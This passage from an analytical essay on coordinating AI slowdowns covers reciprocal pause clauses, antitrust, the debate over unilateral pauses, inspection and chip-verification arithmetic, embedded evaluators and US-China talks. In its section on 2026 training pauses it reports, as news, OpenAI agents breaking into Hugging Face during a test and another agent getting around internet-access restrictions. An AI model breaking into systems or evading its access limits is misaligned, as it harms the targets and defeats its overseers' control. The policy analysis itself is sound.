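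In the model's terms, this clause is a right to withdraw. It should make strict safeguards easier for OpenAI to accept, because the company won't have to keep them while a careless rival takes its customers. But one careless release could loosen safeguards everywhere. If six developers all had such a clause, and each was 90 per cent likely to keep its safeguards when no other developer had dropped theirs, there would be a 47 per cent chance that at least one would give the rest an excuse to loosen theirs. The clause also does not reward rivals for being careful, since OpenAI does not promise to tighten its requirements if they tighten theirs.

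In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building artificial general intelligence. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise rewards a rival for being careful, but a rival could not easily tell when OpenAI would consider the condition met.

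### Competition law

A contract in which rivals agree to hold back a product looks a lot like a cartel. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. European Union law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development, though it exempts some that benefit consumers.

Safety is a weak defence against antitrust claims in American courts. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed structures. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. An AI pause would also involve rivals agreeing to hold back a technology, though it would aim to make the public safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement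 made the public less safe.

A conditional offer may raise antitrust problems even without a contract. In 2004 the head of Valassis, an American publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors that the company would raise its prices, watch whether its only rival did the same, and cut them again if not. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an illegal invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. A company that publicly offers to pause for as long as its rivals do is making the same kind of offer, but about safety instead of prices.

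According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in a September 2026 essay that companies in democratic countries coordinate, with an exemption from antitrust law so that they could agree on limits to the rate of progress. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council of technology advisers, replied that the leading companies wanted to form a cartel and were only pretending to need the law suspended, as World Journal's *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信* reports.

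Sacks has a point, because a joint limit could keep the leading companies ahead. But someone could just as easily make the accusation against a sincere proposal, so the terms of a waiver are better evidence than the applicants' motives. A narrow waiver might cover limits on training but not prices, customers or wages, expire after a year, and require a government official to attend the talks.

Legislation would make both the waiver and the contract unnecessary in the United States, because companies would be obeying a statute rather than making an agreement with their rivals. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that by the end of November Amodei was arguing that federal law was needed because voluntary measures were not enough. Neither a waiver nor an American statute would bind Chinese developers, and Chinese officials dismissed the September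 proposal as a delaying tactic by American companies.

### The dispute over stopping alone

If rivals cannot sign a contract, a company that wants a pause could stop and hope that others follow. People often confuse this unilateral pause with a mutual one. In Scott Alexander's satirical post *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in March 2026, an opponent answers every proposal for a negotiated pause as if it were a plan for America to stop alone.

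In the autumn Alexander attacked the idea of stopping alone, which he called SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), in a post titled "Against SURA". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alexander's definition in a reply of 2 November. Under SURA, companies that take alignment seriously (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Their employees should quit, and governments that share the concern should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries carry on.

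Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. As *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) summarises it, the companies that care about alignment build as large a lead as they can, pause among themselves when AI is about to become dangerous, and use the lead to make one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. Nobody can do this if the careful companies have already stopped and their best people have left.

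The strength of this argument depends on how likely Plan C is to work. Alexander put his overall probability of catastrophe at 25 per cent and gave a very good version of Plan C at least a 90 per cent chance of success. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Oliver Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

Two people can agree about how rivals would respond if the careful companies stopped and still disagree about whether those companies should stop, because they differ on how likely catastrophe is without a global pause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one of them puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 95 per cent with a global pause, 75 per cent if the careful companies race on, and 65 per cent if they stop and nobody follows. Stopping is then the better choice only if it has more than a one in three chance of bringing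 about the global pause. If the other person puts the last two figures at 10 and 5 per cent instead of 75 and 65, a 6 per cent chance is enough.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander criticized a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause that ends if it does not lead others to pause. Under his proposal, a company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research too. It defines the pause around its own teams and projects, which is easier than negotiating a definition with rivals, and offers to adapt the definition with them later. Staff move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs, so the company can start again.

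In the running example, suppose Karl will publish unless Rosa stops first. If she stops and he follows, she gets 4. If he doesn't follow, she resumes and gets s. If she never stops, she gets 2. Stopping first is worthwhile for her when the chance that he follows is above (2 − s) / (4 − s), which is 33 per cent if s is 1 and 9 per cent if s is 1.8. Her readiness to resume also gives a self-interested rival a reason to follow, because he knows he would keep his advantage only if she stopped for good.

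Rosa could instead say that she will stop if Karl does, so she loses nothing if he refuses. Alexander's side can argue that this is the better thing to ask for because companies will agree to it more readily than to a pause. Irving disputes that it is easier to agree to. A conditional promise commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will react. Companies don't usually act on that kind of evidence, but they do know how to decide to stop a training run.

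The choice between a conditional promise and an actual pause also depends on how rivals respond. If the promise has a 10 per cent chance of getting Karl to join, a pause with s at 1.8 needs at least an 18 per cent chance to be as good a choice. It might have that chance, since a pause is visible and requires a sacrifice that a promise alone does not, but nobody has measured either figure.

Whether a pause works also depends on the rival. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, with four possible outcomes. One outcome, called Trust, is an assurance game in which a temporary pause could work. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard rushes to catch up. The newspaper reports that, in the model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse for itself. In that case, a pause by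 the leader would help only if it also changed the laggard's mind about the danger.

Mowshowitz says Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause may fail and that many of the good outcomes come from the fallback. He also agrees that Plan C would be damaged if every careful company stopped unilaterally. But he thinks a few resignations or a limited pause could help both plans by raising the alarm and slowing the race a little, and he denies that most people in the debate want companies to rely on stopping unilaterally. Separately, he rejects on moral grounds the argument that building something that might kill everyone is acceptable because someone else would build it anyway.

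Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied on 28 November and described his confidence as medium. He argues that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and that Plan C fails this test. Each company that thinks it is the careful one has a reason to race ahead of the others, so if everyone followed Plan C, everyone would race. In his view, Plan C is in practice the same as the plan of people who openly want America to dominate AI.

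This objection identifies a weakness in Plan C, which depends on careful companies recognising one another. If A and B each think the other reckless, neither will join the other's pause. But the objection does not show that a company should stop while its rivals carry on, because a rule that works well when everyone follows it can work badly for a company that follows it alone. Irving's version avoids much of this problem because everyone could follow it at once, and a company that followed it alone would lose only the time it took to find out that no one else had joined.

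### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026, which may look like a test of such commitments. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. According to Rodriguez, it used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. In late September it paused training of its most capable models again after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

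In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from expanding capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others were following. Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

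None of these pauses tests reciprocity. To test it, a company would have to state in advance what would count as others following, set them a deadline, and resume if they missed it. OpenAI and Anthropic each tied the end of a pause to their own safeguards, so a rival could not have prolonged it by pausing too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, describes Anthropic's steps as unilateral. Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders published a proposal for flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans. UA.News mentions no matching delay, but Anthropic had not made its own delay depend on one.

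The pauses give some evidence about s. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work for weeks in August and still began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, on 3 September. A leading developer may therefore lose less from a short pause than the fear of falling behind suggests. The evidence is weak because OpenAI chose what to stop and when to restart, and a developer might lose far more from a pause long enough to persuade a rival.

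## Showing each party that the others comply

When the running example includes the grant, a director gains by promising to hold back and then secretly carrying on. Verification is any way that parties or outsiders check whether everyone is keeping a commitment. It can make cheating not worth the risk even if nobody fines the cheater.

### How many cheats an inspector has to catch

Suppose Rosa and Karl have agreed not to publish. If one of them cheats, an inspector finds out with probability d, early enough for the other laboratory to resume its work, and both then end up with 2. A director who cheats while her rival holds back expects

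5(1 − d) + 2d = 5 − 3d

This is less than the 4 from joint restraint when d is above 1/3, so an inspector who misses most cheats can still deter them. The honest director also does better, because she now expects 2d instead of 0. With these payoffs the confidence threshold is

2(1 − d) / (1 + d)

| Chance of catching a cheat | Cheat's payoff | Honest director's payoff | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
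| 20 per cent | 4.4 | 0.4 | None, because cheating pays |
| 40 per cent | 3.8 | 0.8 | 86 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 3.5 | 1 | 67 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 3.2 | 1.2 | 50 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 2.6 | 1.6 | 22 per cent |

When the chance of detection is above one third, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, but the directors still need confidence in each other. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, each needs to be 67 per cent sure that the other will comply, the same as in the ordinary assurance version.

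Inspectors also have to detect cheating in time. If an inspector makes one surprise visit a year and a secret project takes three months, the visit has a 25 per cent chance of falling during the project, which is too low to deter cheating. Two visits on independent dates raise the chance to 44 per cent. Both figures overstate the chance of detecting the project in time, because a visit in its last week comes too late.

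False alarms mean that the inspector must catch more cheats to deter them. If there is a 10 per cent chance that he wrongly reports a breach and the agreement collapses, joint restraint is worth 3.8 points instead of 4, and he must catch 40 per cent of cheats. A fine lowers the detection rate needed. If there are no false alarms and a cheat who is caught also loses 2 points, a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough.

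### Who hears the inspector's findings

An inspection that finds no violation is also evidence of compliance. Suppose Rosa thinks Karl is equally likely to be keeping the agreement or breaking it. A clean report from an inspector who catches half of all cheats raises her confidence that he is complying to 67 per cent, and a second clean report raises it to 80 per cent.

Karl needs to know that Rosa has received this good news. Suppose the inspector reports to each director privately and wrongly accuses an honest laboratory one time in ten. Karl is 72 per cent sure that Rosa will hold back if she gets a clean report on him, and he expects her to publish if she doesn't. Since he can't tell which report she got, he is 65 per cent sure that she will hold back, which is just below the threshold, so he publishes. If the inspector had read both clean reports to the two directors together, Karl would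 have stayed at 72 per cent and held back.

### Inspections that give too much away

Announcing everything an inspector sees would be dangerous for a laboratory or state with secrets to protect. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that this danger is the main reason arms control is rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that a rival can use the information to attack. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

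In the running example, for instance, suppose the secrets exposed by inspection reduce each laboratory's payoff by k. The agreement is then worth 4 − k, and a director who would get 2 without it refuses to sign if k is above 2. If each extra 10 percentage points of detection adds 0.5 to k, inspections work only if they catch between 33 and 40 per cent of cheats. Weaker inspections don't deter cheating, and the directors won't accept stronger ones. Even within that range, each director needs at least 86 per cent confidence in the other. If each extra 10 points adds 0.7 to k, no level of inspection works.

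One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors had to search sites used by the security services that protected Saddam Hussein, since he might have hidden weapons there. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and press reports soon after said that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on those services. Saddam therefore had reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not he had weapons to hide, but obstructing them made it look as if he did.

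Dual-use technology can make compliance harder to show. In a 2023 study, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that arms control is least likely to succeed when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is used throughout the economy. Inspectors then have to look closely at many sites, most of which hold legitimate secrets.

Inspections can be designed to reveal less. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a factory may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during a surprise inspection, provided it makes a reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concerns another way. Using inspectors from a neutral body also helps if that body tells the rival only whether the factory complied.

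### Signals that only a trustworthy party would send

Where inspection is impossible or too intrusive, a party can try to prove its good faith by giving something up. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied such costly signals in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A gesture reassures a rival if only a trustworthy party would find it worth making.

Giving something up doesn't by itself show that a party will comply. Suppose Karl will hold back only if Rosa convinces him that she will too. If Rosa is trustworthy, with the payoffs of the assurance version, convincing him raises her payoff from 2 to 4. If she is untrustworthy, with the payoffs of the version with the grant, it raises her payoff from 2 to 5, because she can publish while he waits. The untrustworthy Rosa gains more from being believed, so she would give up at least as much to convince him as the trustworthy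 one would. If convincing him meant giving up 2.5, only the untrustworthy Rosa would do it.

The gesture has to lower the untrustworthy sender's payoff more than the trustworthy sender's. Suppose Rosa delays her work for six months. This lowers her payoff by 1 if she means to hold back anyway, but by 3.5 if she was counting on winning the grant. A trustworthy Rosa accepts the delay because she ends up with 3 instead of 2, while an untrustworthy Rosa refuses because she would end up with 1.5. If Karl knows these payoffs, he can tell whether Rosa is trustworthy by whether she delays.

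Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Losing those tanks would have mattered much more to a leader who planned to invade Western Europe than to one who didn't, and Western governments could count the tanks as they left. A weak economy gave Gorbachev another reason for the cuts, but they still reduced the Soviet Union's ability to invade.

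### A ban without inspectors

Two arms agreements signed in 1972 differed in how easily each party could check that the others complied. In May, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missiles. Each could count the other's silos by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites. A month earlier, they had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Satellites are less useful for checking compliance with this ban, because a germ-weapons plant looks much like a vaccine factory from space.

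A biological weapons plant can look much like a civilian one, even from inside. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, so the same fermenter may be legal or illegal depending on what its owner plans to do with the contents. The convention created no inspectorate, but a state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five states, including Russia and the United States, have a veto.

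In 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed biological weapons. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a leak, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that plausible. The argument continued until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

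Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. President Richard Nixon had given up the American offensive programme in 1969, but Soviet officials had no way to check. Alibek visited American sites in December 1991 and came away convinced that the American programme had ended. His account suggests that inspections might have removed one motive for the Soviet programme. They might not have stopped it, since a secret arsenal would have given the Soviet Union a bigger advantage over an opponent that had disarmed.

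States began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By 2001 they had a draft that would have required them to declare relevant facilities and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that it would do little to catch cheats and would put national security and commercial secrets at risk. In the running example's terms, the American government thought that d was too low and k too high. Defenders of the draft replied that even imperfect visits would have made cheating harder. The calculation above gives them some support, but only if the visits would have caught at least a moderate share of cheats.

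The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors in 2026. In 2022 its parties set up a working group to strengthen it, including through measures on compliance and verification, and hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025. The parties had not agreed on a verification system by then. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, and their next full review is due by 2027. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI-based verification system. Better analysis of trade records or satellite images could help to choose which sites to inspect, but the country being inspected would still have to let inspectors in.

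### Amodei's pacing plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development and put verification first. He argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the result could have been catastrophic if they had been more capable. He wanted companies to improve their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

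Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. In the first, each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access comparable to that of its own staff. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls the first step the key to making any commitment on pace verifiable.

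The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* describes international agreements that may be possible, from the most feasible to the hardest. The right-hand column of the table adds what someone would have to see to check compliance with each one.

| Agreement | What a verifier would have to see |
|---|---|
| Ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | What users and state laboratories do with the models |
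| Tests before release | The test results, and whether companies already use untested models internally |
| Speed limit on AI that improves itself | How much work AI does on its own successors |
| Substantial limit on the overall rate of development | How much computing power goes into new models, and how efficiently companies use it |

The agreements that governments would accept most easily are harder to check than some others. An outsider could observe at least part of what an overall limit would cover, because large data centres are hard to hide. The speed limit concerns work inside a company's own computers, and an outsider can't see that work at all.

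According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's November essay, Anthropic already voluntarily keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Only someone with access to Anthropic's internal records could tell whether the company had waited.

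The same problem weakens Anthropic's clearest costly signal, its delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long would hurt a company most if it was trying to win the race, which is what makes it a costly signal. But a rival can't see whether the model would have been ready in November. A company that was short of computing power, or stuck on a technical problem, could announce the same delay without giving anything up. If outside evaluators confirmed that the run had been ready to start, the announcement would be much better evidence.

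Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators and the speed limit. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the others as risk assessments before companies train models or use them internally, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. A law would let each company expect its American rivals to face the same checks. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI company Argil, objected that the plan pays great attention to aligning AI but ignores how to align the officials who would control it. Companies would indeed learn little about their rivals' compliance from a regulator they thought was biased or influenced by the largest companies.

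### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic gave employee-level access to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, but may not share customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

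METR's team has the highest of three levels of access.

| Level | Evaluators | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and others | Narrow reviews | Anthropic must approve |
| Middle | Not named | More information | No approval needed |
| Highest | METR | Similar to an employee's | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require limited redactions |

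METR's right to publish could create common knowledge, because every rival can read the same report and know that the others can read it too. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. It can remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. By contrast, SecureBio's findings stay private unless Anthropic allows their release.

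Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But American bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, which its depositors had not seen. METR's freedom to publish would do more to reassure rivals.

The arrangement also eases the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. Anthropic regards details of its computing and training as commercially sensitive, but it lets METR see far more than a competitor could. METR then publishes evidence and reasoned conclusions instead of the raw information. Competitors therefore have to trust METR's judgement and independence.

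They may also doubt that six people can see enough. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a small team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. If the six could examine a fifth of what happens at Anthropic, they would notice a breach that left traces in only one place 20 per cent of the time, which is not often enough to deter it in the running example. They would notice a breach that left traces in three unrelated places 49 per cent of the time. A large training run involves many teams, budgets and machines, so it would probably be much easier to notice than one researcher using a new model a week too early.

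Embedded evaluators can check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow "at the level of nuts and bolts", as Amodei put it in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This doesn't show that the practices are good enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), considers even Anthropic's idea of the highest standards woefully inadequate, so a report that Anthropic was meeting them would do little to reassure readers who agree with him.

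So far, the assurance runs mostly from Anthropic to its competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and added "we will do the same" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). In October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* still described OpenAI's move as a promise. OpenAI can learn from METR's reports what Anthropic is doing, but Anthropic needs similar reports from inside OpenAI, and both need them from Google and the other developers. The access is also voluntary. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that until companies settle and publish their measures, independent audits will remain under company control.

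### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for artificial intelligence). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have both an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board will oversee all this and receive the reports.

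Outsiders can easily find out whether a company has hired an auditor and appointed a committee, but not what the auditor told the committee, unless the company or the auditor publishes it. If Karl's auditor reports only to Karl's board, Rosa learns that an audit took place but not what it found. The audit should still give her some confidence if she thinks a laboratory that planned to cheat would have avoided one, but the accord lets each company choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single method of testing, so even published reports might be hard to compare.

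Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the commitments should give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended. Joint restraint requires a different kind of confidence. The companies promised to control their models, but none promised to slow down or to leave any model unbuilt. Even a perfect audit under the accord could show all six keeping their promises while they raced as fast as they could. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

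The accord may still be useful later. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the signers accepted that turning the steps into law might make sense. If they settled on one auditing method and published the results, they would have much of what they needed to check compliance with a future limit.

### Talks between the United States and China

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the U.S. and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI around the time of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. At the end of the visit, they announced regular talks and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's announcement. The wording differs slightly, with the White House referring to "Super Intelligence"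 and the Chinese State Council to "AI", but both governments publicly confirmed the same two commitments.

What would count as an incident is less clear. Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

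The channel depends on each government reporting its own failures. A report would be fairly convincing, because a government has little reason to invent an embarrassing accident. Silence would be much weaker evidence that nothing had happened, because a company might have hidden an incident from its government, or the government might have decided to keep quiet. Messages would presumably stay between the two governments, so an incident could become common knowledge in Washington and Beijing while other countries and rival companies knew nothing of it.

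In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Knowing how the other side tests its models would help each government interpret any test results they might exchange.

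Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But the leaders announced no major breakthrough, and Washington had tightened technology export restrictions only days earlier. Back in Washington, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails". KJZZ, in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), found no further details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

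Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included this. Without an agreed text, the two governments may have different ideas of what they accepted, and neither can be sure how the other understood it. The promise would also be very hard to check, because a missile that waits for an officer's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the wait. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

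### Checking limits on computing power

A limit on computing would give inspectors something physical to count, because training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips. Only a few companies can make these chips, and the data centres that hold them use so much electricity and cooling that satellites can find them. However, counting chips does not show how they are being used, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

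In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether AI developers comply. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on, a short code that nobody could use to reconstruct the model. The developer would keep records of how it trained each model. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, match their fingerprints to the developer's records, and repeat small parts of the training to check that the records were accurate.

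The sample can be small. If an agreement forbids training runs on 10,000 chips or more, and a country has declared 200,000 chips, a forbidden run would occupy at least 5 per cent of them.

| Chips in the sample | Chance of finding a forbidden run |
|---|---|
| 8 | 34 per cent |
| 14 | 51 per cent |
| 45 | 90 per cent |

Checking eight chips would be just enough to deter cheating in the running example. But this works only for chips that the inspectors know about. If outsiders had a one in five chance of finding a secret data centre, a cheat would train the model there, and d would be 20 per cent however many declared chips the inspectors checked. The chips would also have to record fingerprints during the forbidden run, and inspectors would have to read them before it finished.

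Inspectors could use several methods at once. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and co-authors described six largely independent layers of verification, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistle-blowers. If each layer caught only 25 per cent of breaches and the layers were fully independent, together they would catch 82 per cent. But a government that controlled both the data centre and the staff might defeat several layers at once, and engineers have yet to build and test much of the technology.

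Both sides would also need to trust the equipment. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia, the American chip designer, over suspicions that its H20 chips contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions. Nvidia denied it. A monitoring device designed in one country would face the same suspicion in the other, so engineers from both would probably have to examine the design and choose at random which finished devices to take apart.

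A limit defined by chips would also need regular revision. As developers find more efficient methods, a training run below the limit can produce a more capable model, so the danger could grow even while inspectors confirm full compliance.

If each government relied only on its own satellites and informants, it might become confident in the other without knowing whether the other was confident in it. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in 1972 by creating the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials met in private to discuss doubts about compliance with the missile agreements. The United States and China could use such a body to hear the results of chip inspections together, without publishing details that would help an attacker.

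## Dealing with non-members, breaches and expiry

When an inspector or a joint commission finds a breach, the other parties have to decide how to respond. A party considering cheating will take their likely response into account. If the parties deal with each other repeatedly, refusing to cooperate in future may be enough punishment.

### How repetition enforces restraint

Suppose Rosa and Karl face the version with the grant every year, each time over a new result. Each holds back until the other publishes, and then publishes every year from then on. Let w be the weight a director gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Impatience and doubt that there will be a next year both lower w.

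A director who cheats gains 1 at once and loses 2 in every later year, as in the discussion of the AI race, so restraint is worthwhile when w is at least (5 − 4) / (5 − 2), or 1/3. This assumes that the other director finds out within a year. If detection takes n years, the cheating director gets 5 in each of those years, and the condition becomes wⁿ ≥ 1/3.

| Years before the other director finds out | Weight needed |
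|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.87 |

A developer that sees a 30 per cent chance each year that somebody will permanently win a race can give each year's payoffs at most 0.7 times the weight of the previous year's. With these payoffs, the threat deters it if rivals notice a breach within three years, but not if they take four.

The directors still need some confidence in each other. If Karl will publish every year whatever Rosa does, she loses 2 points by holding back even once. Her confidence threshold for starting to cooperate is 2(1 − w) / (1 + w), the same formula as for an inspector who catches a proportion w of cheats. The threshold is 67 per cent when w is 0.5 and 11 per cent when w is 0.9, so directors who expect a long future together need little confidence in each other to start cooperating.

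The threat to withhold later results also depends on there being some to withhold, so it is useless against a director who is about to publish the last dangerous result in her field.

### When a breach may be a mistake

Publishing forever after one breach is a strong deterrent, but it ends an honest agreement if the breach never happened. Suppose that w is 0.9 and that each year of honest restraint carries a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm that both directors believe. A permanent response then has a 65 per cent chance of ending an honest agreement within ten years. The directors could instead both publish for a fixed time and then return to restraint. The table shows the average yearly payoff, with later years weighted less, and the share of real breaches that must be detected so that a director gains nothing by cheating.

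| Response to an apparent breach | Average payoff if both are honest | Breaches that must come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Publish for one year | 3.83 | 71 per cent |
| Publish for two years | 3.71 | 44 per cent |
| Publish for five years | 3.46 | 29 per cent |
| Publish for good | 3.05 | 21 per cent |

Directors with good inspectors can therefore forgive breaches quickly, while those with poor inspectors have to threaten more and lose more to false alarms.

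The outcome is worse if only one director misreads the other. Suppose each copies what the other did the year before, and Rosa wrongly believes that Karl published. They then take turns publishing while the other holds back, and each averages 2.5 instead of 4. If each ignored one apparent breach in three, this alternation would soon end. A rival who published every year would still average only 3, less than the 4 from mutual restraint.

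In 1995, Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod tested rules for responding to breaches in computer tournaments with random errors. A forgiving rule did very well against players that had not adapted to errors, but a contrite rule did better against players that had. Under the contrite rule, a player that breaks the agreement by accident accepts the retaliation without striking back. A player can do this only if it knows what it did, which is a reason for laboratories to report their own accidents.

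### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

In 1958 the only three states that had tested nuclear weapons stopped testing without signing a treaty. On 31 March, days after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, this put great political pressure on the American government. The United States continued its own long series of tests while scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a system to detect tests was feasible.

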